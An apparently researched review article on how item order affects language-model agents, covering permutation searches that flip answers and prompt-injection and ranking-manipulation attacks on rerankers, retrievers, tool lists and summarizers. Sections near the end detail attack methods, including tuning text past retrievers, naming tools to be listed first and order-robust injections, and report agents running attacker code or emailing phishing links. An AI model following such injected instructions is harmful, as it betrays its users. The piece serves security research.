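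Other work supports the idea that the number of steps matters less than how an agent decides to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that when small models were told their budget and their source kept failing, they mostly waited until the last permitted action to answer. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without any gain in success. According to *DoGBench* (2026), search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered too early in 76.5% of runs on another benchmark, SeekBench.

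### When rank makes no difference

Coding agents are a counterexample. They often search for files and receive a long list of file names, which the software may split into chunks. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) found no case in one public tool service's logs of an agent asking for a second chunk, but logs from two other organizations did contain such cases.

A further experiment tested whether the order of files within the first chunk mattered. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, read a description of a software problem and a list of files, then named the file most likely to need changing. The better ranking listed the right file first in about 70% of the 100 tasks, compared with 50% for the weaker ranking. Switching to the better ranking changed each model's accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

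Petrova and colleagues conclude that the right file has to be in the first chunk but that its rank there hardly matters. The models received the whole chunk and didn't have to open anything, and one file usually fitted the problem better than the rest. An adversary who reorders such a list of files would gain more by moving the right file out of the first chunk than by lowering its rank within it.

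### The first offer to arrive

When agents negotiate with each other, the options may arrive one at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searches a directory, messages businesses, receives proposals from their agents and pays for one.

The researchers tested the effect of position in the search results by listing three identical businesses in different orders. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose the business listed third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

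The order proposals arrived in had a much larger effect. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first one in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first. But the smallest advantage they report is only 4.5-fold, from GPT-4.1, which chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. When the third proposal's share is close to zero, a few choices can change the ratio a lot.

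This may be due to early stopping more than position bias. An agent that pays as soon as it receives an acceptable proposal never compares it with later ones. That would explain how the same model can treat three positions in a list equally and still almost always accept the first offer it receives.

Accepting the first offer harms the customer only when a better one arrives later, and the evidence on how often that happens is mixed. When the researchers gave agents the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did better than picking at random among suitable businesses, so they must have partly considered price. But when the number of search results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and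 colleagues suggest that agents contacted less suitable businesses and accepted their early offers, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

A seller can influence the order in which offers arrive without any access to the platform. It usually can't move up in a list of search results without persuading or paying whoever ranks them, but it can make the first offer just by replying faster, for example by using a smaller model or a prepared proposal. Suppose three sellers reply after one, two and six seconds, and the customer's agent checks its messages after three seconds and then pays. The third offer arrives too late to be considered, however good it is. The platform can produce the same result by delaying a message. If the agent waited until a deadline and then read all the offers together, speed would matter much less, and the remaining risk would be ordinary position bias.

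No one seems to have directly repeated the first-proposal test on 2026 models. Kireyev cites the finding and tests models as recent as GPT-5.4, but shows them all the hotels at once, so the results don't measure the effect of arrival time. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports a related effect in simulated trading, where the first price posted influenced later opening offers, even from agents on the other side of the market.

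*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example of how costly early commitment can be. A seller's agent received opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50 from three buyers and immediately pursued the highest bidder, though another buyer was willing to pay far more. The agent captured 1.5% of the available gain. After reinforcement learning, it used its first three turns to test all three buyers and captured 84.7%.

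## Can an attacker find an order that changes the answer?

Most of the experiments described so far compared a few orders the researchers had chosen in advance and averaged the results over many cases. An attacker who can test orders beforehand needs only one that works on the case at hand. The worst-case order, the arrangement of the given items that most favors the attacker, can do far more damage than an average one.

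### How quickly a search succeeds

A list of n items has n! orders, which is 24 for four items, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. An adversary rarely has to try them all. If a share q of the orders changes the answer in some case, the chance that m random tries include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

| Share of orders that change the answer | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
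| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An experimenter who tries one random order per case can't tell how many more answers an attacker could change by trying several. Suppose one random order changes 10% of the answers. If 10% of the possible orders change the answer in every case, an attacker who tries ten random orders per case will change about 65% of the answers. If instead a tenth of the cases change under any new order and the rest never change, ten tries will still change only 10%.

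A search also picks up random errors. If a model gives a wrong answer at random in 3% of runs, ten runs will include at least one wrong answer 26% of the time, even if order has no effect. Researchers therefore have to rerun the order they found before attributing the error to it.

### Multiple-choice questions

*Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (Zong, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early search of this kind. The researchers reordered the options of each question until the model made a mistake or no orders were left, so a model got credit only if it was right in every order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option exam questions.

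| Model | Original order | Every order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.8 | 40.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.7 | 33.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.2 | 18.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40.9 | 6.2 |

Reordering the options could overturn 38% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers and 85% of Llama-2-7B's. A model that always answers "A" gets about 25% in any one order but 0% in the worst case. Zong and colleagues therefore make the models look worse than they are when they stress that many of the worst-case scores were below the 25% expected from guessing.

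On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a search took an average of 17.2 tries to find an order that changed a correct answer by Llama-2-70B, and 8.0 tries for Llama-2-7B. These averages seem to count a question whose answer never changed as 24 tries. If so, the search took about five tries on the vulnerable questions for both models, although the larger model had fewer of them.

Zong and colleagues also checked whether the models were just biased against one position. With the right answer always in the same place, Llama-2-7B scored between 31% and 60% depending on the place, far above its worst-case score of 6%. This gap doesn't rule out a fixed preference, because a search can also move the most tempting wrong option into the favored place. Better evidence is that removing a model's fixed preference for each letter raised the worst-case score only from 6.2% to 6.4%. The arrangement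 of the wrong options evidently mattered too, as it did when LLaVA switched from Mickey Mouse to Bugs Bunny.

Newer models still have this weakness. Decision models are language models that choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability, instead of writing text. Some web agents use them to pick the next click. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) reports that under the worst-case order, these models kept between 35.8% and 86.5% of their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Larger models tended to do better, but one with 27 billion parameters lost only about 3 points less than one with 2.2 billion. Models were also more sensitive to order when there were more options.

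The damage grows when a task has several steps. The most robust model kept 88.8% of its average success at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. This is close to the 55% (0.888<sup>5</sup>) expected if the losses at each step were independent. Eight of the ten models kept less than half of their average success by the fifth step.

### The order of worked examples

Prompts often include a few worked examples of the task. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, tested whether an adversary could make Llama-3-8B's answers worse by reordering those examples. They used 100 inputs from each of two tasks, continuing a conversation and explaining why something happened, with two to six examples per prompt. They scored each answer by how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer.

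An attack counted as successful if the score under the chosen order was far enough below the average over all orders of the same examples:

$$\frac{\mu-\omega}{\mu}\ge\delta$$

Here μ is the average score, ω is the score under the adversary's order, and δ is the required drop, for example 50%. If an answer scores 60 on average and 28 under the adversary's order, the drop is 53%, so the attack succeeds when δ is 50%.

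The first attack tried every order, up to 720 with six examples. At the 50% threshold, it succeeded on over half of the inputs in one dataset and over 80% in the other. The second attack used a small separate network, called P-Net, trained to propose orders that made the language model's errors larger. P-Net could then propose an order for a new input without testing the alternatives, and it succeeded almost as often as the first attack.

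P-Net had a large advantage because its input included the correct output, which an attacker preparing a prompt for someone else's question would usually have to guess. The scoring may also exaggerate the harm, since a good reply in a conversation can share few words with the reference. Some of the successful attacks may have produced answers that were different but no worse.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues measured average and worst-case scores on four tasks after ordinary fine-tuning of the same model.

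| Worked examples | Possible orders | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 59.7 | 30.6 |

Adding examples raised the average score, but it also gives an attacker more orders to choose from. Two examples can be arranged in two orders and four examples in 24, and the lowest of 24 scores will usually be lower than the lowest of two. The researchers then used P-Net to train a model to resist harmful orders.

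### Following the gradient

Trying every order becomes impractical for longer inputs. A table with ten rows of data and five columns can be arranged in 10! × 5!, or about 435 million, ways without changing its facts. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a faster search for tables, called Adversarial Table Permutation.

The difficulty is that orders are discrete. A program can swap two rows or leave them alone, but it can't swap them slightly and see whether the model's answer gets slightly worse. The method gets around this by temporarily allowing partial swaps. One can write an order as a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row and each column. The relaxed version allows fractions, as long as each row and each column still adds up to 1. Mathematicians call it a doubly stochastic matrix. For two items, a full swap and a partial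 swap look like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.7\\0.7&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

In the partial swap, the first place holds a blend of 30% of the first item and 70% of the second. That blend can't be written as text, but the model turns text into numbers, and a program can blend those. The program can then compute the gradient, which shows how changing each fraction would affect the probability of the right answer. It moves the fractions in the direction that makes the right answer less likely and repeats this 20 times. A penalty on mixed values pushes the fractions toward 0 or 1. Finally, the program chooses the real order closest to the final fractions. The search takes about ten seconds per table on one data-center chip.

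Dong and colleagues tested it on WTQ and FeTaQA, which use Wikipedia tables, and TATQA, which uses financial tables. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the reference answer. The table gives Qwen2.5-14B's average scores.

| Arrangement | WTQ | TATQA | FeTaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| One random order | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Most harmful of 20 random orders | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
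| Gradient search | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The gradient search found the most harmful orders on all three datasets. But on WTQ, two-thirds of the total loss came from replacing the original order with a random one, and the rest came from optimization. Nineteen more random tries lowered the WTQ score by only 0.03. If a tenth of the orders had been harmful for each question, 20 random tries would have found a harmful order for 88% of the questions. The harmful orders were probably concentrated in a limited set of questions, and the first random order had probably already caused wrong answers to many of them.

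Even a random order lowered the model's score a lot, so the original arrangement must have helped. Column order seems to be the main reason. Reversing the columns lowered the TATQA score from 0.47 to 0.32, while reversing the rows lowered it only to 0.43. The software writes out a table row by row, so moving a column changes the word order within every row and can put the row's label at the end.

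Some rearrangements may also have removed information. A row in a financial table can depend on a heading in the row above it, and shuffling separates the two. Dong and colleagues excluded questions that referred to the order of the table, such as those about the first or last row, but this wouldn't exclude questions about rows that depend on their neighbors.

### Closed models

The gradient search needs the model's weights, so it can't run directly on models that companies offer only as a service. For two of those, Dong and colleagues tried random orders and an evolutionary search, which keeps the most harmful orders found so far, recombines them and tests the new orders. The evolutionary search used 30 queries per question.

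| Model and dataset | Original | One random order | Most harmful of 20 | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, WTQ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, TATQA | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, FeTaQA | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5, WTQ | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5, TATQA | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5, FeTaQA | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

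The average effect of shuffling can understate the harm an attacker could do. A developer who shuffled each FeTaQA table once would have seen GPT-4o's score drop by 0.04, but 30 queries were enough to find orders that lowered it by 0.19. In all six rows, the evolutionary search did at best slightly better than 20 random tries, so an attacker wouldn't need a clever method.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, searched for harmful orders against Jev, a closed decision model from the company TypeSafe. They attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, using up to 128 queries per question. The service returns probabilities along with its decisions, so they could use these to see when an order was getting closer to changing the answer.

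Reordering the answer options changed only 2.4% of Jev's decisions, even after the search. On questions that required combining several facts, searching for a new order of the evidence changed 18 of 25 decisions (72%), while a single try changed 2 (8%). Only these 25 questions qualified for the evidence test. They came from at most five scenarios, and the 95% confidence interval for the 72% runs from 33% to 100%.

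The two tests also differed in difficulty. For most questions in the full benchmark, Hu and colleagues used Jev's own stable answer as the reference, which favors questions that Jev finds easy. For the evidence questions, they computed the answers independently and excluded half of the original 50 because Jev didn't answer them reliably. The remaining 25 may have included many close calls.

If 8% of the orders had been harmful for every evidence question, half of the searches would have succeeded within nine queries, but the median successful search took 107. This is partly because the search continued until the wrong answer was ahead by a clear margin. Harmful orders must also have been rare for many of the questions. Random errors can't explain the result, because Hu and colleagues sent each order they had found three more times and counted it only if at least two of the answers were wrong.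 They needed this check because Jev gave a wrong answer in 0.17% of identical reruns, which would produce at least one error in 128 queries about 20% of the time.

An attacker doesn't always need to search for a harmful order, because some ordering patterns work across many cases. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested models on inputs of many labeled items and varied where the items with the majority label appeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 81.7% accuracy, with a gap of 40 points between the best and worst patterns. More than half of the models did worst when the majority items were in the middle.

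An attacker can find fewer orders that change the answer when the question is easy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a study in which Tamba tried every answer order on four commercial models. Tamba could detect position bias only where a model's usual accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

Bounite and Iklassov found that models judging whether an agent may take an action also change some of their decisions when the same evidence is reordered.

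### What the adversary needs beforehand

Most of these searches compare each output with a known right answer. Dong and colleagues also tried a version of the gradient search that doesn't need the right answer. It looks for an order that makes the output as different as possible from the original. On WTQ, this version lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score to 0.28, compared with 0.26 when the search used the right answer. An attacker with the model's weights therefore loses little by not knowing the answer.

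Knowing the input in advance is probably a harder requirement. The adversary has to test orders on the same question and items that the model will later read. A store could do this for common requests, such as a search for headphones under $100, but not for a question it has never seen, unless it tested orders while the agent waited. An agent's input also includes what it read and wrote in earlier steps, which an outsider usually can't predict.

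A small change in format can affect which orders work. Zong and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on the same reorderings with different option labels. Its pattern of responses stayed fairly similar when lowercase letters replaced capitals, with a correlation of 0.76. With Roman numerals, the correlation fell to 0.36, although the model's accuracy in the original order hardly changed. An order that changes a model's answer in the attacker's tests may therefore fail if the agent's software labels the items differently.

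An adversary without access to the agent's model could search for an order on another model and hope it works on both. Hu and colleagues tested the evidence orders they had found against Jev on eight open models. The orders changed between 6% and 50% of those models' correct decisions, so the attack was less reliable than on Jev itself. A model update could have a similar effect, as the changes in Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest.

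### Any error or a chosen one

These were all searches for orders that made the answer wrong or lowered its score, not for orders that produced a particular wrong answer. One of Dong and colleagues' examples asks which Australian sports competition had the largest average attendance. With the original table, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the State of Origin series. With the harmful order, it copied out a garbled version of the table, then gave the maximum as 62 without naming any competition. That order would be enough for an attacker who wanted the system to fail, but it wouldn't make the system name a different competition.

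Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing any error, because fewer orders lead to it. Suppose 30% of orders produce a wrong answer, split evenly among three wrong options. An attacker who tries ten random orders has a 97% chance of finding some error, but only a 65% chance of finding the chosen one. If no order leads to that answer, searching longer won't help. With only two options, the two goals are equally hard because there is only one wrong answer.

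A seller who wants an agent to pick a particular product may not need to search for an order that works. With the small models that booked whichever hotel came first, putting a hotel first was usually enough. Searching is more useful against a model without such a simple preference, where the harmful order differs from case to case.

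## How do ranking manipulation and prompt injection use position?

The attackers in the previous section searched for a harmful order of items that someone else had written. Sellers, reviewers and tool developers usually control the wording of one item but not the order of the list. Search engines and rerankers also read that item, so its wording affects its position. That position can then affect whether the wording influences the agent.

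### Writing for a higher rank

*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) is an early description of the problem. A conversational search engine puts the text of several websites into a language model's input, and the model writes an answer, such as a ranked list of products. Even without an attack, models differed in how much a product's name, page content and position in the input affected its ranking. The researchers then added text to the pages of low-ranked products to move them up. A second language model wrote that text by trial and error, branching out from the versions that had worked best so far. An attacker can do this using only the search engine's answers, without access to the inside of its model.

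Many systems now also use a language model as the reranker, which gives an attacker another model to influence. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues of three ranking methods. In pairwise ranking, the model picks the more relevant of two passages. In setwise ranking, it picks the most relevant from a small set, and in listwise ranking it writes out the order of the whole list.

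The tests used two kinds of injected text. One was an instruction to the model to name the passage as the most relevant, and the other redefined relevance so that the passage would qualify. Each test added the text to a passage that the model had not ranked first, and counted as a success if the model then ranked it first. The table gives the success rates for web search passages. Each rate is based on up to 4,096 tests, and the setwise and listwise tests used four passages at a time.

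| Model | Command, pairwise | Command, setwise | Redefinition, pairwise | Redefinition, setwise | Redefinition, listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 73.0% | 3.3% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 87.2% | 8.0% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 90.0% | 95.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

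The ranking method mattered most for the two smallest models in the table, especially when the injected text redefined relevance. Switching Qwen3-8B from setwise to pairwise ranking would stop most of those redefinition attacks, but the direct command would still succeed 96% of the time. The three largest models nearly always put the attacked passage first, whatever the method. Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, possibly because they follow instructions more reliably, though Qwen3-0.6B was more vulnerable than several bigger models.

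Yin and colleagues also tested position, but only by placing the injected text at the beginning or end of a passage. They shuffled the order of the passages, so these results don't show whether the attacked passage's place in the list mattered. The two placements usually worked about equally well in pairwise ranking. In setwise ranking, placing the text at the end often worked better, by roughly 20 points for most Qwen3 models when the text redefined relevance.

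The difference was clearer when the researchers measured the quality of a complete ranking. For each question, they took 100 passages from a keyword search, added the injected text to every irrelevant one, and had a model rerank them all by the setwise method. They then scored the top ten from 0 to 1, with a higher score for placing relevant passages nearer the top.

| Llama-3.1-8B as reranker | Score |
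|---|---|
| No attack | 0.69 |
| Command at the beginning of each irrelevant passage | 0.52 |
| Command at the end of each irrelevant passage | 0.16 |
| Keyword search alone, without reranking | 0.51 |

The reranked list was still about as good as the keyword search when the command was at the beginning, but far worse when the same command was at the end. Scores for 14 of the 15 models were lower with the command at the end, by 0.11 on average. These scores overstate the likely harm because, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, no real attacker could alter every irrelevant passage and leave the relevant ones alone. They are better evidence that the same words can have very different effects in different positions.

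Two Flan-T5 models, whose encoders have no causal mask, almost completely resisted the attacks. Their rankings stayed as good as before, and in the pairwise and setwise tests the attacked passage came first in fewer than 8% of cases. Yin and colleagues suggest that an encoder that reads in both directions is less prone to favor the last instruction it encounters. But these models also differ from the others in age and training, and no experiment isolated the mask's effect. Their listwise results don't show whether they resist attacks, because neither model produced a valid list even without one.

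### The attacker's tool, first or last

In those tests the wording changed the ranking, but in Agent Security Bench the ranking affected how well an injected instruction worked. The benchmark's 400 cases cover ten kinds of agent, such as a financial analyst and a medical advisor. Each agent has two harmless tools, and the benchmark adds an attacker's tool that comes with an injected instruction. The attack succeeds if the attacker's goal appears in the record of the run, which happens when the agent calls the attacker's tool.

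Bounite and Iklassov ran every case twice, once with the tool names in alphabetical order and once in reverse. This put the attacker's tool first in one run and last in the other, without changing any of the wording.

| Agent's model | Attacker's tool last | Attacker's tool first | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.2% | +18.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 29.1% | 35.7% | +6.6 |
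| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.8% | 25.2% | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.2% | 62.8% | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.2% | 10.0% | +1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.2% | 20.5% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 9.0% | −2.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of successful attacks rose from 118 to 193. The likely reason is a preference for the first-listed option, which many models also show when choosing among harmless tools. For the last four models in the table, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The 400 cases come from only ten scenarios. When Bounite and Iklassov treated each scenario as one observation, the rise remained significant for the two Llama models but not for Mistral-Nemo.

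An attacker who could choose the better of these two orders for each case would gain little over always listing the tool first. Against Llama-3.1-8B, 84 attacks succeeded only with the tool first and 9 only with it last, so choosing case by case would raise the total from 193 to 202. In the previous section's searches for harmful orders, by contrast, the order that worked varied from question to question.

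The attacker's tools came first because of their names. All 400 attacker tools have names like "DiagnosisManipulation", which start with a capital letter, while the 20 harmless tools have lowercase names with underscores. Computers usually sort text by each character's numeric code, and the standard code puts every capital letter before every lowercase one. A programmer who sorted the tools just to make the test repeatable would have put the attacker's tools first in every case without intending to.

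The same could happen outside a benchmark. If an agent's software sorts its tools by name, a developer can influence a tool's position by choosing its name, much as businesses once picked names that would come first in the phone book. Someone who can only write text would then also have some control over position, without having to influence any model.

### One random number, different verdicts

The benchmark normally leaves the order of its tools to Python's random hash seed. In one case, an attack on an agent acting as a psychological counselor failed under a seed that put the attacker's tool last and succeeded under another that put it first.

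Llama-3.1-8B's verdict differed between two seeds in 14.2% of cases on average and 17.0% at most. The averages for the other six models ranged from 2.3% to 9.5%. Repeating a run with the same seed on the same server produced the same verdicts. The differences between seeds largely cancelled out, so no model's overall success rate varied by more than 5 points.

Bounite and Iklassov compared verdicts for the same case under two seeds 20,770 times to check that the seed affected the verdicts only through the order of the tools.

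| Order of the tools under the two seeds | Comparisons | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 5,439 | 0 |
| Different | 15,331 | 1,313 (8.6%) |

Once the tools were ordered by a rule that did not depend on the seed, changing the seed no longer changed any of the seven models' verdicts.

Order effects of this size can be mistaken for the effect of a defense. The benchmark's original paper reported 39 results for three defenses that add text to the prompt, with a median effect of 2.75 points. The defense that worked best on Llama-3.1-8B was a warning wrapped around the user's task, which lowered the attack success rate by 21 to 23 points. With no defense, moving the attacker's tool from first to last place lowered it by 18.8 points. The warning also made agents less useful. In about a third of the attacks it stopped, the agent called no tool.

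These results come from open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. Bounite and Iklassov also ran Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, but those models changed so many verdicts between identical runs that the researchers could not isolate the effect of the seed.

### More pages instead of a better place

Position mattered much less in a test with fabricated web pages. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked agents 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of ten search results with pages that promoted a particular product or service. Averaged across six kinds of manipulation, the rate at which agents recommended the promoted product or service ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4 mini at 0.8%.

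For Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers also varied the number of fabricated pages and their rank. When the pages seemed to come from independent sources, one page succeeded 39% of the time, two pages 55% and three pages 77%. Copies of a single page added almost nothing. Moving three pages from the top of the results to the middle or bottom made no significant difference. If each placement had 44 runs, one per question, only a difference of about 18 points or more would have been significant, so position could still have a smaller effect.

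A difference between the tasks may explain the contrast with Agent Security Bench. An agent that picks a tool must choose one item from the list, whereas an agent that writes a recommendation can combine information from several pages. If the same claim appears on three pages, the agent may notice it wherever those pages are in the results. An attacker would then gain more by adding another page to the results than by moving an existing one up, so the effect would come from the composition of the results rather than their order.

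### Getting past the retriever

Both of these experiments ensured that the agent received the attacker's text. Agent Security Bench adds the malicious tool to every list, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the search engine would return the fabricated pages. Outside the laboratory, an attacker's text must first rank high enough to reach the agent.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* measured how often a malicious text appears in the top five search results. The researchers added one such text to each of 11 collections, which held between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, and tried 100 ordinary questions on each collection. The text never reached the top five before any tuning. The researchers then added a few words that a program had chosen to bring the text's embedding closer to the question's. With those words, the text reached the top five nearly every time on most collections, and usually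 more than 80% of the time on the hardest ones.

To reach the top five, the attacker's text only has to match the question better than the fifth-best honest document. Success therefore depended mostly on how many good answers the collection already contained, and little on its size. In the collection of web passages, the fifth-best honest document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed (1 would be a perfect match). Common questions with many good answers should be harder to attack than obscure ones.

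The attacker also has to know roughly what the user will ask and which embedding model the system uses. Rewording the question reduced retrieval by less than 10 points on most collections, but changing the embedding model often had a larger effect. Text tuned for one small open model appeared in the top five results only 10% of the time with OpenAI's model.

They also tested complete agents that searched a collection of emails, one of which was malicious. The table compares an untuned attack that was assumed to be in the agent's input with a tuned attack that the agent had to find by searching.

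| Agent and goal of the attack | Assumed in the input | Found by search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini runs the attacker's code | 4% | 26% |
| Several GPT-4o agents working together run the attacker's code | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini emails a phishing link | 87% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini emails a copy of the malicious instructions | 83% | 46% |

Assuming that the attack email is retrieved could therefore make an attack look weaker or stronger than it was. The search returned the tuned email essentially every time, so failed searches can't explain the lower rates. The added words, or the other emails around the attack, must have changed how the agents responded. Each rate covers only ten questions with five runs each, and some rates varied widely between runs, so the direction of the smaller differences is uncertain.

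### Getting past the reranker

That study had no reranker. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the study of rankers, tested a product search with a retriever, a reranker and a final model. The team noted that earlier papers reported success rates of up to about 80% for text that promotes a product, but had fed the altered product description straight to the final model. In their system, the retriever returned ten products, the reranker passed on five, and the final model recommended three. Qwen3-8B served as both the reranker and the final model.

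They took products that the reranker had placed last of ten, altered their descriptions with seven published attacks, and ran the search again. An attack succeeded if the product appeared among the three recommendations, which required it to pass every stage:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{top 5}\mid\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{recommended}\mid\text{top 5})$$

The table gives averages for two retrievers. The conditional rates are calculated from the published figures. The second column shows the success rate when the researchers kept the altered product in the retriever's top ten but still reranked the list. CORE, a method from 2026, uses a language model to refine the text, as does the method by Pfrommer and colleagues. The last row averages three attacks that use a model's gradients to choose individual tokens.

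| Attack | Success if retrieval is assumed | Retrieved | Top 5, if retrieved | Recommended, if in top 5 | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 43.5% | 59% | 35% | 72% | 14.8% |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | 56.8% | 88% | 49% | 94% | 40.3% |
| CORE, written as a review | 55.0% | 92% | 66% | 76% | 46.8% |
| CORE, written as reasoning | 49.5% | 95% | 71% | 79% | 53.5% |
| Three gradient attacks | 1.8% | 75% | 5% | 34% | 1.3% |

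The fixed instruction lost the most because it had nothing to do with the product. Adding it made the description a poorer match for the search, and the retriever dropped 41% of the altered products. The attack by Pfrommer and colleagues worked almost every time once the product was in the top five, but more than half of the products it altered never ranked that high. One version of CORE did better in the full system than when the researchers assumed the product would be retrieved, because its text echoed the shopper's request and improved the match.

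Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially overstated the threat. That is fair for the fixed instruction, but less so for the other attacks. Across the first four rows, average success fell from 51% to 39%, which is still a serious problem. The gradient attacks succeeded at most 2.5% of the time even when retrieval was assumed, so the pipeline did not cause their collapse, contrary to what Yin and colleagues suggest. No attack exceeded 59% with either retriever even when retrieval was assumed, so the retrieval step alone cannot explain the gap between these results and the 80% in earlier papers.

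The reranker often helped the attacker. In a separate test, the researchers fixed the ten retrieved products and compared the results with and without reranking. Reranking raised the attack's average success by 16.5 points, because the injected text also worked on the reranker and moved the product up. Cutting the list to five then lowered average success by 4.6 points. When a reranker reads the same text as the final model, the injected text has two chances to work. In this test, the same model did both jobs.

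The effect of position also differed between the two stages. When Yin and colleagues swapped an altered product between sixth and tenth place in the input, the reranker was more likely to promote it from tenth, while the final model was more likely to recommend it from sixth. A low initial rank could therefore be less of a handicap. A product that barely makes the retriever's top ten is near the end of the reranker's input, where the injected text works better, and if the reranker promotes it, it appears near the front of the final model's input. The researchers tested only these two positions and one model, chosen partly because it was easy to attack, so other systems may behave differently.

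### Text that works from almost any place

If position helps an injection, a system's operator might hope to stop attacks by keeping the order unpredictable. How well this works depends on how much the text relies on its place. Suppose a list has n items and the injected text succeeds with probability p<sub>i</sub> when it is in place i, ignoring the order of the other items. An attacker who controls the order gets the largest of these probabilities. If the order is random, the attacker gets their average:

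$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

In a list of ten, a text that works 95% of the time in last place and 5% of the time elsewhere would succeed 14% of the time under random order, while one that works 80% of the time in every place would be unaffected. Llama-3.1-8B's results in Agent Security Bench fall between these extremes. The attack succeeded in 48.2% of cases with the tool first and in 38.1% when Bounite and Iklassov averaged over random orders, so randomizing removed the advantage of first place but most of the attack's success remained.

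*ObliInjection* shows that an attacker can design text to work in many different orderings of a list. The attacker contributes one item, such as a product review, and wants the model to give a particular answer, for example that the product is useless. The attacker doesn't know the other items, how many there are or how the software will order them, but can have a language model write realistic substitutes. A program then mixes the attacker's text with different substitutes in many random orders and estimates how likely the model is to give the desired answer. It keeps changes to the text that raise the average likelihood, so a version that works only at the end of the list scores poorly.

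The researchers tested the result on real reviews and news articles that the program had not seen. The table gives the average success rate across seven open-weight models when just one item came from the attacker.

| Attack | Summary of 100 reviews | Summary of 6 news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Combined Attack, a hand-written instruction | 5.9% | 22.2% |
| Neural Exec | 7.1% | 36.5% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 56.8% | 40.1% |
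| ObliInjection | 99.0% | 98.7% |

The three older attacks either assume that the attacker's text comes last or ignore the order. Order can't explain all of their lower success rates, because the methods also differ in other ways. With reviews, JudgeDeceiver succeeded 99.2% of the time on one Qwen model and 0.2% on a Llama model, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as order. But ObliInjection worked almost every time even though the attacker never knew where the injected text would appear, so unpredictable order doesn't stop injection by itself.

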